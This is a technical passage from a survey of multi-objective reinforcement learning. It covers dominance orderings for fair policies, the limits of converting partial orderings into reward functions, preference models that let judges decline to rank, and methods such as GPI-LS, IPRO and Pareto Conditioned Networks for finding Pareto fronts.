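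Their theorem about entangled states gives no rate, but they prove one for a simpler case, in which every way of dividing a fixed total among n recipients is equally likely. The chance that one random division majorizes another is then at most a constant times (log n / n)^(1/16). Without the constant, this bound falls very slowly, from about 0.73 for a thousand recipients to 0.50 for a million.

The true decline is probably faster. Cunden, Facchi and colleagues (2021) had already proved in *Generic aspects of the resource theory of quantum coherence* that the chance tends to zero in this simpler case. In their simulations with up to 1,024 recipients, the chance fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.405). At that rate, doubling the number of recipients reduces the chance by about a quarter, whereas adding a single group under Pareto dominance halves it.

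The decline is slower because running totals overlap. Any one running total is equally likely to favour either division, like a single group's return in the Pareto case. But the total for the worst-off six includes the total for the worst-off five, so the two usually favour the same division. Jain and colleagues explain that running totals far enough apart are nearly independent, so each additional total of this kind roughly halves the chance that they all favour the same division.

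Policies in training rarely have equal totals, but the 2021 proof by Cunden and colleagues does not depend on them. It uses only the running totals at the bottom of the distribution, and shows that with enough recipients, some of these are almost always higher under one policy and some under the other. The argument therefore carries over to generalized Lorenz dominance when, for example, each group's return is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The share of ranked pairs again tends to zero, but it is never below 2/(d + 1).

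One related ordering has exact answers both with and without equal totals. Suppose everyone agrees which group has the strongest claim, which the second strongest and so on, but not how much more each should count. The ordering then compares running totals in that order, without sorting. Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Volume of Comparable Pairs Under Semigroup Majorization*, prove that with n groups and equal totals, one random outcome ranks above another with probability exactly 1/n. Either outcome can be the higher one, so the ordering ranks 2/n of all pairs, or 20% with ten groups. If the totals can differ and the returns are independent, a classical theorem about random walks gives 2 × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. With ten groups, this is 35%. The share is higher than with equal totals because an outcome with a larger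 total tends to lead in most of the running totals too. With only two or three groups, unequal totals lower the share.

The table gives the shares for independent returns from a common distribution, with no fixed total.

| Groups | Pareto | Sorted returns, position by position (lower limit for generalized Lorenz) | Running totals in an agreed order of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
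| 3 | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 10% | 25% |

Many pairs that majorization leaves unranked are close to being ranked. The 2024 paper by Cunden and colleagues also shows that with many recipients, mixing a small amount of some third division into one random division is usually enough to make it at least as equal as another. The amount needed slowly tends to zero as the number of recipients, n, grows. In these random divisions the worst-off recipient typically gets about 1/n² of the total, compared with an average of 1/n, so a small redistribution can change which division gives its worst-off recipient more.

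*Extreme Value Statistics for Majorisation Partial Orders* (Bisi, Cunden and colleagues, 2026) takes m random divisions and finds the least equal division that is at least as equal as all of them. Measured relative to the average share, this division approaches an even split only if m grows faster than exponentially with the number of recipients. Random search would therefore need an enormous number of attempts to get near the top of the ordering.

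### Two chains of decisions

Random vectors don't reflect the structure of a decision problem. Perny and colleagues construct two problems that show how much this structure matters. In the first, a program makes N decisions in a row, and each gives a reward to one of two groups. The rewards are successive powers of two, so every sequence of decisions produces a different result. The possible return vectors are (x, 2^N − 1 − x) for every whole number x from 0 to 2^N − 1. The two returns always sum to 2^N − 1, so one group can gain only if the other loses, and all 2^N vectors are Pareto-optimal.

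Ten decisions give 1,024 vectors. Generalized Lorenz dominance rules out all of them except (511, 512) and (512, 511), because every vector has the same total and these two split it most evenly.

The second problem changes the exchange rate, so the second group loses two points for each point the first group gains. The vectors are now (x, 3 × 2^N − 2x), where x runs from 0 to 2^(N−1) − 1. The first group is always worse off, so the running totals are (x, 3 × 2^N − x), and whatever raises the first total lowers the second. Generalized Lorenz dominance therefore ranks none of these vectors above any other, and with ten decisions all 512 remain.

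Together the two problems show that the ordering can settle how to divide a fixed total between two groups, however many ways there are to do so, but not how much of the total to give up for the sake of the worse-off group, even if that is the only question. Settling the second problem would take only one further judgement, which is whether the worse-off position counts more or less than twice as much as the better-off one. If it counts more, x = 511 is best, and if it counts less, x = 0 is best. A single unresolved moral question can therefore leave a large set of policies undominated.

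The size of these sets is also a computational problem. Perny and colleagues note that deciding whether any deterministic policy dominates a given return vector is NP-hard under either ordering, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They instead compute a small set of policies that comes within a chosen percentage of every trade-off.

### Why countries are easier to rank

Real income distributions are much easier to compare by dominance than random vectors. Bishop, Formby and Thistle (1991), in *Rank dominance and international comparisons of income distributions*, applied rank dominance and generalized Lorenz dominance to two international data sets. Moore, in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure*, reports that rank dominance, which compares sorted incomes position by position, ranked about 75–78% of country pairs, and generalized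 Lorenz dominance ranked about 82–84%. Japan ranked above 16 other countries but was incomparable with 9.

The shares were lower in *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty* by Bishop, Formby and Smith (1993), which used statistical tests to compare ten western countries. Comparing sorted incomes ranked just over half of the pairs, and generalized Lorenz dominance ranked another quarter. Western countries probably differ less in average income than the countries in the larger data sets, which may explain some of the gap.

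In the 1991 comparison, the preference for equality added only about 6 or 7 percentage points. Bishop, Formby and Thistle concluded that much of the ordering's power "derives from efficiency preference rather than equity preference". Allanson and Hubbard (1998), in *On the comparative evaluation of agricultural income distributions in the European Union*, explain that a higher average can make up for a loss of equality, but no gain in equality can make up for even a slightly lower average. For example, if a rich country has incomes of 5, 15 and 40 and a poor one has 2, 4 and 6, the worst-off person's share is 8% in the rich country and 17% in the poor one. Yet the rich country's running totals of 5, 20 and 60 all far exceed the poor country's 2, 6 and 12.

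This makes the country figures a poor guide to policies that divide a fixed budget. If those policies also produce about the same total welfare, generalized Lorenz dominance depends almost entirely on how they distribute it. Lorenz curves often cross, as Beach (2022) notes in *Better Off or More Apart?*, and when they do, the ordering ranks neither policy above the other. The country figures are more relevant to policies that differ in overall competence, such as a trained policy and an untrained one.

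### Early and late in training

The policies a program tries during training differ from random draws because the early ones contain mistakes that hurt everyone. For example, software for the health programme might keep contacting people who have moved away, and correcting that would free staff time for every group.

A simple model shows how much such common gains matter. Suppose the change in each group's return is the sum of a common part, shared by all d groups, and an individual part. All the parts are independent and come from one distribution that is symmetric around zero. Every group gains exactly when the common part, with its sign reversed, is smaller than all d individual parts. Reversing the sign does not change its distribution, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among the d + 1 numbers, and it is the smallest with probability 1/(d + 1). Every group loses with the same probability,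 so Pareto dominance ranks the old policy against the new one with probability 2/(d + 1). For ten groups, this is 18%, compared with 0.2% without the common part.

As training fixes the mistakes that hurt everyone, more of the remaining changes help one group at another's expense. With two groups, each group's return has a direction of steepest increase in the space of the program's parameters. If the angle between these directions is θ degrees, a small random change moves both returns the same way with probability 1 − θ/180. This probability is 1 when the directions coincide, one half when they are at right angles, and zero when they are opposite, as they normally are at the Pareto front.

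If the current policy is on the front, the ordering should rank no nearby policy above it. But rankings become rare before the policy reaches the front. When the two groups' directions of improvement are 170 degrees apart, both groups could still gain, but only one random change in 18 produces a ranking and only one in 36 is an improvement. A learner that can calculate both directions could find an improvement without guessing. For a learner that relies on trial and error, the figures for independent random outcomes probably understate the signal early in training and overstate it near the front.

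### Noisy returns

So far we have assumed exact returns. In practice, a program estimates them by averaging over a limited number of trials, so some comparisons are wrong. Suppose it compares each of ten entries correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. If one policy is truly better on all ten, the program will find this with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the remaining cases, the pair almost always looks incomparable, because a complete reversal would require ten errors at once.

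Noise can also make one policy appear to dominate another when it doesn't. If the true differences are as random as in the first calculation, only 60% of the pairs that appear to be ranked really are. In the other 40% or so, the policy that appears to dominate leaves at least one group worse off. Pairs with exactly one such group make up 32% of the total.

A strict comparison does worst when a change helps a few groups and leaves the others alone. A change that helps two of ten groups and doesn't affect the other eight is a Pareto improvement. But noise makes each of the eight unaffected groups equally likely to appear better or worse off, so the estimates show dominance only about 0.35% of the time. Sorting introduces another error because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be below the true minimum, which puts policies with noisier estimates at a disadvantage.

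Economists who compare income surveys use statistical tests to deal with this. Beach describes a two-step procedure that first tests whether the two lists of numbers differ at all. If they do, the second step tests each entry separately, and one distribution dominates when it is significantly better on at least one entry and significantly worse on none. More entries mean more chances of a false alarm, so the threshold rises with the number of entries. At the usual 5% level, a difference has to be about 1.96 times its standard error with one entry, 3.25 times with ten, and 3.64 times with twenty.

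Such a test can rank more pairs than a direct comparison of the estimates, because tiny reversals no longer count. When Allanson and Hubbard compared farm incomes in twelve European countries, allowing for sampling error let them rank far more pairs conclusively. In training, the test would let a program classify a change as an improvement if it helps two groups and leaves the other eight unaffected.

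It also weakens the guarantee from "nobody is worse off" to "there is no significant evidence that anybody is worse off", which is easy to satisfy when the program has run few trials. The program needs about 2.8 times as many trials for a difference of a given size to pass the threshold for ten entries as for one, and halving the difference quadruples the number of trials. Near the front, where the remaining improvements are usually small, much of the training could go into finding out whether one policy dominates another.

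## Can an incomplete ordering be turned into a reward function?

Standard reinforcement learning needs a number for every action, but a dominance ordering only compares actions and leaves some pairs unranked. A designer could look for a reward function that agrees with the ordering on every pair the ordering ranks. But no single reward function can also leave the other pairs unranked, because it either ranks or ties every pair.

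### What a single reward can agree with

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the less strict aim. Their designer has a partial ordering of policies and wants a reward function that gives the higher-ranked policy in each ranked pair a higher expected return. Unranked pairs impose no condition. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning it can depend only on the current step. They proved that such a reward exists for some partial orderings but not for others.

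Pareto dominance causes no difficulty, because any weighted sum in which every group has a positive weight agrees with it.

A reward function cannot always reproduce the ordering given by generalized Lorenz dominance. Suppose the health programme runs a morning and an afternoon session, and the software contacts either an older person or a low-income person in each. Each contact is worth 1 to that person's group. Contacting older people in both sessions returns (2, 0), and contacting low-income people in both returns (0, 2). The other two policies contact one person from each group, in either order, and return (1, 1). Generalized Lorenz dominance ranks these two policies above the two that contact only one group.

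A Markov reward here consists of four numbers, one for each choice in each session. The two mixed policies together use each number once, and so do the two one-sided policies. The two pairs therefore have the same combined return, so the mixed policies cannot both score higher than both one-sided policies. A reward that favours older people in the morning and low-income people in the afternoon would rank the reverse timetable last, although the two timetables are equally fair. This example has the same structure as one from Abel and colleagues, where a program must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

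The designer can work around this by adding a record of the morning's contact to the state, so that the afternoon's reward can depend on it. Over a long series of contacts, however, the record must include how much each group has received, and the number of possible states grows quickly.

To find out whether a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues calculate how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. A policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the matching reward, so every ranking in the ordering becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. They then use a *linear program*, a standard method for solving such systems, to look for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest possible margin. If no positive margin is possible, no suitable reward exists.

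This calculation is fast, but it requires knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action, which a program in training usually doesn't know. This matters because an ordering can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single reward function that works in both.

Abel and colleagues also ran the test on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and the reward had to make all of them optimal and no others. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that a single reward may fail to make exactly the policies on a Pareto front optimal, since a front often contains very different policies.

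### When only the return vectors matter

A reward that favours one timetable over its mirror image ranks one policy above another even though each group's return is the same under both. Most people who care about the groups' welfare would not want that. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if a ranking covers every pair of policies and depends only on their return vectors, a single Markov reward can reproduce it only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does.

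The proof describes each policy by its expected visit counts. The policy's return under any reward, including each group's, is a linear function of these counts. Two policies that give every group the same return must tie in the ranking, so they must also have the same return under any single reward that reproduces the ranking. Skalse and Abate show that this holds throughout the space that the visit counts span, not just for those that actual policies produce. A linear function that stays the same whenever all the groups' returns stay the same must be a linear combination of those returns, and its coefficients are the weights.

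The theorem excludes max-min, which ranks policies by the return of the worst-off group, unless the same group is worst off under every policy. It also excludes rules that rank policies by one group's return and use the next group's only to break ties, apart from a few trivial cases. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem with one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, and concluded that social welfare must be a linear combination of individual welfare.

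A designer who replaces a dominance ordering with a single Markov reward, and wants policies with the same return vector to tie, has therefore chosen weights for the components of that vector, whether the reward came from a linear program, a neural network or a committee.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, some far more flexible than a Markov reward. But it defines an objective as something that ranks or ties every pair of policies, so a dominance ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked, does not qualify.

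Designers can also set a weaker requirement, that the best policy under the reward be undominated. Zhou, Raman and colleagues do this in *Tiered Reward* (2022) for tasks with goals to reach and obstacles to avoid. One policy dominates another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and it is strictly better on one of these counts at some point. They tested 1,000 random rewards on a small map, each scoring goals above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava. The best policy was dominated for 90.5% of these rewards.

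In one of their examples, the reward is −1 for lava, −0.9 for each step on an ordinary square and 0 for the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. Wandering for ever gives a total discounted reward of −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9, so ending up in the lava scores much better. Zhou and colleagues fix this by making the goal worth more, and the obstacle worth less, than wandering for ever. This guarantees an undominated policy without knowledge of how the environment works. With groups of people, any set of positive weights gives the same guarantee, but the exact weights still determine which undominated policy is chosen.

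### Rewards with several entries

A reward with several entries can express more than a single-number reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a threshold for each entry and calls a policy acceptable if its return reaches all of them. In the two-session example, if each group has its own entry with a threshold of 1, the two mixed policies are acceptable and the one-sided ones are not.

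Miura proves that this always works for policies that do not randomise, as long as no acceptable policy has exactly the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. The construction needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy. If policies can randomise, it fails only when an unacceptable policy has the same visit counts as a mixture of acceptable ones. However, the thresholds only separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones and do not rank the policies within either class. Someone also has to decide how much each group is owed, and people may dispute that as much as they dispute weights. Miura leaves a version based on Pareto dominance to future work.

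*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) comes closer to translating an incomplete ordering directly. In its example, a robot bee pollinates a garden. The owner most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then another kind of flower, and least wants it to pollinate only daisies, only orchids or nothing. The owner does not rank the two outcomes in between against each other: pollinating two kinds of flower but not starting with tulips, and pollinating tulips alone.

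Wind, birds and a weak battery mean that a policy produces each outcome only with some probability. For every outcome, Rahmani and colleagues calculate the probability of ending up with that outcome or one that ranks above it. In the garden this gives three numbers that can vary:

- the probability of the favourite outcome
- the probability of the favourite outcome or two kinds of flower in another order
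- the probability of the favourite outcome or tulips alone

An incomplete ordering can be turned into a reward function if the reward is a vector. Treating each probability as a separate reward makes this an ordinary multi-objective problem, whose Pareto-optimal policies are undominated under the owner's ordering. Suppose two policies both reach the favourite outcome 30% of the time and the worst 20% of the time. The first produces two kinds of flower 40% of the time and tulips alone 10%, and the second does the reverse. Their reward vectors, which give the probabilities of the favourite, the favourite or two kinds, and the favourite or tulips alone, are (0.3, 0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.7). Neither vector dominates the other, so the policies remain unranked, as they are in the owner's ordering.

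The smallest number of scores such a vector needs is often hard to find. Two scores each are enough to represent the ordering of the four garden outcomes themselves, for example (3, 3), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0). But Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that finding the smallest number for a finite partial order is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether three are enough.

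### Judges who decline to rank

So far the designer has started with an ordering, but many systems have to learn one from people. The usual method assumes that every pair can be ranked. A judge sees two attempts at a task and picks the better one. Training then fits a reward under the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of picking the first attempt rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its return increases relative to the second's. If the judge will not choose, developers commonly discard the pair.

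Drago and colleagues argue that such refusals carry information. They cite experiments in which people put off decisions more often when the options favored different objectives, and one in which people who were free to defer chose more consistently than people who had to decide. Judges may also decline because a question is unclear, but the paper models only refusals that come from conflicting objectives.

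Its judges have four labels: better, worse, equal and incomparable. The model assumes that a judge scores each attempt on d objectives, where the designer knows d but not the scores. These hidden scores are called utilities. Write δ for the list of differences between the two attempts' utilities. A suitable model has to meet four conditions:

- "better" is the most likely label when the first attempt is far ahead on every objective
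- "worse" is the most likely when it is far behind on every objective
- "equal" is the most likely when there is no difference
- "incomparable" is the most likely when the first attempt is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on all the others

Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can meet all four conditions and also have a convex loss. The loss measures how badly the model fits the labels, and here it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to them. If the loss is convex, training that reduces it step by step cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

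The proof uses differences of the form (x, −x), where one objective gains what the other loses. When x is very large, whether positive or negative, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four labels, so its probability settles above 1/4 and its loss levels off. The loss is convex in x, and a convex curve that levels off in both directions is flat. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore the same number p for every x, including x = 0. At x = 0, "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is below 1/2.

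The probability of "equal" must fall to zero in both directions. If it stayed above zero at either extreme, convexity would make it at least as high there as at x = 0. But it is above p at x = 0 and must be below p at the extremes. That leaves "better" and "worse" to share 1 − p at each extreme, and since each must stay below p, neither can fall to zero. Their losses therefore level off in both directions too, which makes both probabilities constant. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, the probability of "equal" must also be constant, and hence zero everywhere. This contradicts the requirement that "equal" be the most likely label at x = 0.

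### Scoring preference by the sum and conflict by the spread

The model that Drago and colleagues propose extends Bradley–Terry. It gives each label a score, and the probability of a label is proportional to e raised to its score. The scores are:

- better: half the sum of the entries of δ
- worse: minus half that sum
- equal: a constant α
- incomparable: γ times the spread of the entries of δ, plus a constant β

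The spread is the square root of the sum of squared distances from the average entry. The positive number γ sets how readily conflict leads the judge to decline. The table shows the probabilities for two objectives with the illustrative values α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Utility differences | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
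| (4, −4) | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| (4, 0) | 51% | 1% | 19% | 29% |
| (4, −2) | 19% | 3% | 19% | 59% |

In the fourth row, the first attempt Pareto dominates the second, but the spread is not zero because the entries differ in size, even though no objective gets worse. If γ were 1 instead of 0.5, "incomparable" would become the most likely label. For "better" to stay more likely than "incomparable" whenever one attempt dominates, γ has to be below about 0.71 with two objectives and between about 0.31 and 0.61 with three.

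With four or more objectives, every value of γ makes the model either miss some Pareto improvements or classify some sacrifices as improvements. Suppose there are four groups. If γ is above about 0.58, the model classifies a large gain for one group, with no change for the others, as a conflict. If γ is lower, it classifies a large gain for three groups and an equally large loss for the fourth as a clear improvement.

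### What the labels can recover

If training finds the best-fitting parameters, the learned label probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons N grows, with an error bound that shrinks like 1/√N. This assumes that the judge follows the model and that utilities are linear in known features of each attempt. If training gets stuck in a local optimum, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink with more data. That term is proportional to the share of "incomparable" labels, which are the labels that reveal conflict. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues have a procedure that avoids local optima by splitting the training problem into a manageable number of convex problems, but they have none for three or more.

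A model can predict the labels correctly without identifying each objective. The model here uses only the sum and the spread of the utilities, so sets of utilities that agree on both fit the labels equally well. The sum can always be recovered from the labels. With two objectives, so can everything else except the overall size of the conflicts and which objective is which.

With three objectives, infinitely many rotations around the line of equal utilities leave the sum and the spread unchanged. For example, a quarter turn changes a difference of (2, −1, −1) to about (0, 1.73, −1.73). Before the turn, one group gains and two lose, but afterward the first group is unaffected and the third loses what the second gains. If the same rotation applies to every utility, we can't tell the original utilities from the rotated ones, however many comparisons we collect.

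The size of the conflicts cannot be determined from the labels, because doubling it and halving γ does not change the labels. The designer therefore has to fix γ in advance. With two objectives, if the designer sets γ to twice its true value, weights from 0 to 1 on the learned objectives correspond to weights from only 0.25 to 0.75 on the real ones. The resulting policies all lie on the true Pareto front, but those for people with more extreme views are missing because the choice of γ has narrowed the range of weights without anyone discussing it.

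With three objectives, a rotation can do more harm. If a designer puts all the weight on the first learned objective, a half turn makes this equivalent to weights of (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) on the real ones, so the program earns reward for making the first group worse off. Drago and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the chosen weights are close enough to equal. A little geometry shows that this safe region covers about 60% of all possible weightings of three objectives. Outside it, they prove that no other policy can improve every real objective by more than a quarter of the widest range of any objective.

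They give no such bound for more than three objectives and call the guarantees there vacuous. Equal and nearly equal weights remain safe, but the safe region shrinks to about 30% of all weightings for four objectives and 0.06% for ten. They conjecture that four labels can identify only a limited number of objectives under any model. Their gridworld example, a small simulated map with two and three objectives, illustrates the ambiguity but provides no evidence about how people would use the fourth label.

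Other methods avoid the ambiguity by collecting more information from judges. In some, judges give a separate preference for each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In another, judges see a weighting of the objectives and choose the better attempt under it. The rotation problem arises mainly when the objectives are only implicit in a judge's preferences. In the health programme, the designer already knows who the groups are and can measure each group's return directly.

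### The ranking hidden inside the total

Because the sum can always be recovered, so can the policy that maximises it. That policy is best under equal weights on the learned objectives, so the method may be recommending an equal weighting even though it was designed to respect incomparability.

The model gives each utility the same coefficient in the score for "better", so the weights are equal on the learned scales. But those scales come from the judge's labels. Suppose an extra healthy year for an older person shifts a judge from "worse" towards "better" as much as two extra healthy years for a low-income person. The fitted utilities will then count the older person's year double, so the total contains the judge's own exchange rate between healthy years for the two people.

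The model learns this rate even from pairs that the judge mostly labels "incomparable". For any pair, "better" is e^S times as likely as "worse", where S is the sum of the utility differences. In the table's last row, 59% of the labels are "incomparable", but "better" is still about seven times as common as "worse". With enough labels, the ratio of "better" to "worse" would determine S for every pair, which would give a complete ranking.

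The model therefore assumes that judges who decline to choose still have an underlying preference that follows an exact weighting. This may be true of some judges, but others may have no view, and their occasional choices may reflect fatigue or the wording of the question. Using the total as a reward would turn those choices into moral weights that the judges never endorsed. To avoid this, designers need to keep the learned reward as a vector and use a multi-objective algorithm, despite the ambiguities.

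### Learning one reward from partial rankings

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that fits a single reward function to incomplete rankings. LEOPARD turns pairwise preferences and demonstrations of good and bad behaviour into partial orderings. For example, it ranks a good demonstration above whatever the program currently does.

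For each attempt, the method forms a set containing that attempt and everything ranked below it. It then adjusts the reward to make that attempt the likely choice from the set, using the same exponential rule as Bradley–Terry. If the total loss falls below log 2, the learned reward agrees with every ranking in the data, because each attempt then has more than half the probability in its set and so a higher reward than anything ranked below it.

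Unranked pairs contribute nothing to this loss. In the first example of the health programme, policies A and B both ranked above C but were not ranked against each other. The loss rewards a gap between A and C and between B and C, but it doesn't reward putting either A or B above the other. The neural network still assigns each policy a number, and whether A or B gets the higher one may depend on the network's starting values, a smoothing term in the loss, or how the network generalises from other comparisons. The AI then pursues the higher-scoring policy as if somebody had preferred it. An explicit weighting would at least let people see and dispute the choice.

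Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot run. When it learned from both preferences and good demonstrations, its average performance over 16 runs beat two existing methods on all four tasks. However, a computer generated all the feedback from a single known reward. The gaps in the rankings were therefore missing information about a complete ordering, and a single reward is well suited to filling such gaps. The tests included no pairs that were unranked because people's interests conflicted.

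## How does a learner find a whole Pareto front?

Training can still use an ordering that no single reward can express. Most methods collect many policies, usually aiming for the Pareto front. Some train for one weighting after another and keep the resulting policies. Others use dominance to select which past attempts a program should imitate, or adjust a policy only in directions that raise every return.

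### Training for many weightings

The simplest approach trains policies on different weighted sums of the objectives. Each training run has a single reward, so it has as much signal as ordinary reinforcement learning. The aim is a *convex coverage set*, a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible weighting.

There are infinitely many weightings, so the search needs a rule for which to try next. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, propose one called GPI-LS. The health programme can illustrate it. In the two-group example, policy A returns 10 to older people and 2 to low-income people, and B returns (6, 5). Suppose two further policies are possible: F, which returns (1, 8), and G, which returns (8, 3). The search then runs as follows:

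1. Train with all the weight on older people, which produces A, and with all of it on low-income people, which produces F.
2. Find the weighting at which A and F tie. With a weight of 0.4 on older people, both score 5.2.
3. Train at that weighting. This produces B, which scores 5.4.
4. Do the same at the new ties, which are at 0.375 for F and B and at 3/7 for B and A. Neither run finds anything better, so the search ends.

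Five training runs cover every weighting. Checking the two extreme weightings and the weightings where the best stored policies tie is enough, because the gap between the best possible score and the best stored score is largest at one of these points. Between two neighbouring points, a single stored policy is the best in the collection, so the best stored score follows a straight line. The best possible score is the highest of many straight lines, so it can only bend upwards, which makes the gap largest at one end.

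With more objectives there are many more ties, so GPI-LS needs a rule for which to try first. It builds a temporary policy that, in each state, takes the action with the highest predicted score under any stored policy. This policy is never worse than the best stored policy, and the next training run uses the weighting where it improves on that policy the most. Alegre and colleagues prove that the search ends with a convex coverage set after finitely many runs if every run finds an optimal policy. If each run falls short of optimal by at most ε, the final set also falls short by at most ε under any weighting.

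### Policies that no weighted sum selects

GPI-LS never finds G, one of the compromises that Vamplew and colleagues described. G is on the Pareto front, but A or B scores higher under every weighting. G comes closest at a weight of 3/7, where it scores 5.14 and A and B both score 5.43. Trying more weightings doesn't help, because weighted sums reach only *supported* policies, those that are best under at least one weighting.

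As before, missing such a policy matters only if the program is not allowed to randomise, since a coin toss between A and B returns (8, 3.5) on average and dominates G. But there are good reasons to avoid randomising. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) notes that randomising makes faults hard to reproduce and that people dislike it in medical applications. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives the example of a reservoir policy that is optimal on average but has some chance of draining the reservoir onto the towns below.

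Memory can sometimes replace randomisation. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a program can collect a package for a reward of (3, 0) or deliver one for (0, 3). Without memory or randomisation, the program has to repeat the same action for ever, for a total return of (30, 0) or (0, 30) with a discount factor of 0.9. If it remembers its last action, it can alternate between the two, for a return of about (15.8, 14.2).

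Delgrange and colleagues prove a hardness result for deterministic policies that is similar to Perny and colleagues' but needs only two objectives. They show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a policy without memory or randomisation can reach a given return vector. In the task their proof uses, one of several visitors arrives at random, with known probabilities, and the policy assigns each visitor to one of two destinations. To send visitors to the first destination with a probability of exactly 0.37, for example, the policy must assign it a set of visitors whose probabilities add up to 0.37. Finding such a set is the subset-sum problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. If policies may use memory and randomisation, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as long as the number of objectives is fixed.

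Röpke and colleagues' method, IPRO, reaches the unsupported policies by using reference points instead of weightings. Suppose the search has found A, B and F. IPRO takes the lower of A's and B's returns for each group, which gives the reference point (6, 2), and looks for a policy that exceeds this point for both groups. It subtracts the reference point from each policy's returns and maximises the smaller margin. A has margins of 4 and 0, B has 0 and 3, and G has 2 and 1, so IPRO selects G. The full rule also divides each margin by the range of its objective and adds a small multiple of the margins' sum to break ties.

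Each search shrinks the space left to search. If no policy exceeds the reference point for both groups, IPRO discards the region above that point. If the search succeeds, as it does with G, no policy can be better than G for both groups. IPRO can therefore calculate how much it might still be missing. Before it finds G, an undiscovered policy between A and B could beat the nearest known one by up to 3 points for some group, and afterwards by up to 2.

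The guarantee can require many more searches as objectives are added. If the method stops once it can miss no more than a tenth of each objective's range, Röpke and colleagues' upper limit is 10^d − 9^d searches for d objectives, which is 19 for two objectives, 3,439 for four and about 6.5 billion for ten. Each search is a training run, although the runs can share a network.

IPRO was tested on three tasks. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades fuel against the value of treasure, the front includes unsupported policies. IPRO found the whole front in every run with two of the three learning algorithms it was combined with, and GPI-LS did not. In a three-objective mining task designed so that weighted sums would suffice, GPI-LS came slightly closer to the full front. In a four-objective task with a robot arm, the best version of IPRO came closest, but it needed more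 training than methods that learn several policies at once.

### Choosing which runs to imitate

A learner can also store return vectors and use dominance to decide which to keep. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that can follow. Pareto Q-learning, which Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé introduced in 2014, stores a set of return vectors instead.

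In the earlier two-session programme, each contact is worth 1 to that person's group. The afternoon offers (1, 0) or (0, 1). Contacting an older person in the morning adds (1, 0) to both, so the set for that action is (2, 0) and (1, 1). The set for contacting a low-income person instead is (1, 1) and (0, 2). The learner merges the two sets and deletes any dominated vectors, leaving (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Someone can then choose one of these, and the learner takes the actions that lead to it.

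Pareto Q-learning uses dominance directly and needs no weights, but the sets it keeps can double in size with every decision, as they do in Perny and colleagues' chain of decisions. Michailidis and colleagues count it among the early methods that work only in small environments.

Pareto Conditioned Networks replace the stored sets with a single neural network. Reymond and colleagues train it in a repeating cycle:

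1. The program acts, at random at first, and records complete runs.
2. For every step of a run, it stores the state, the number of steps left, the return collected from there to the end, and the action taken.
3. The network learns to predict the action from the other three. This is ordinary supervised learning, like labelling photographs.
4. The program picks an undominated return from its records and raises one randomly chosen entry. The increase is at most one standard deviation of that entry among the undominated returns.
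5. It runs the network with this slightly higher return as the target, subtracting each reward from the target as it arrives, and adds the new run to its records.

The store has a fixed size, so the program has to delete some runs. It tends to keep runs whose returns are close to an undominated return, and it doubles the penalty for distance when a return has close neighbours. Without the doubling, the store could fill up with near-copies of a few policies.

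This method uses dominance to choose which recorded runs to keep as training data, but not to compute the gradient. The network is trained to predict the recorded actions more accurately, whether or not the run was a good one. To improve on those runs, the method asks the network for slightly more than any of them achieved and relies on it to generalise. An incomplete ordering is less of a handicap here, because when neither of two runs dominates the other, both can be kept.

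Outcomes that depend on luck are a greater problem. Suppose one action yields 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always yields 6. The lucky runs look best, so a network given a target of 10 repeats the first action and gets 5 on average. Röpke and colleagues say the method is for environments without chance events.

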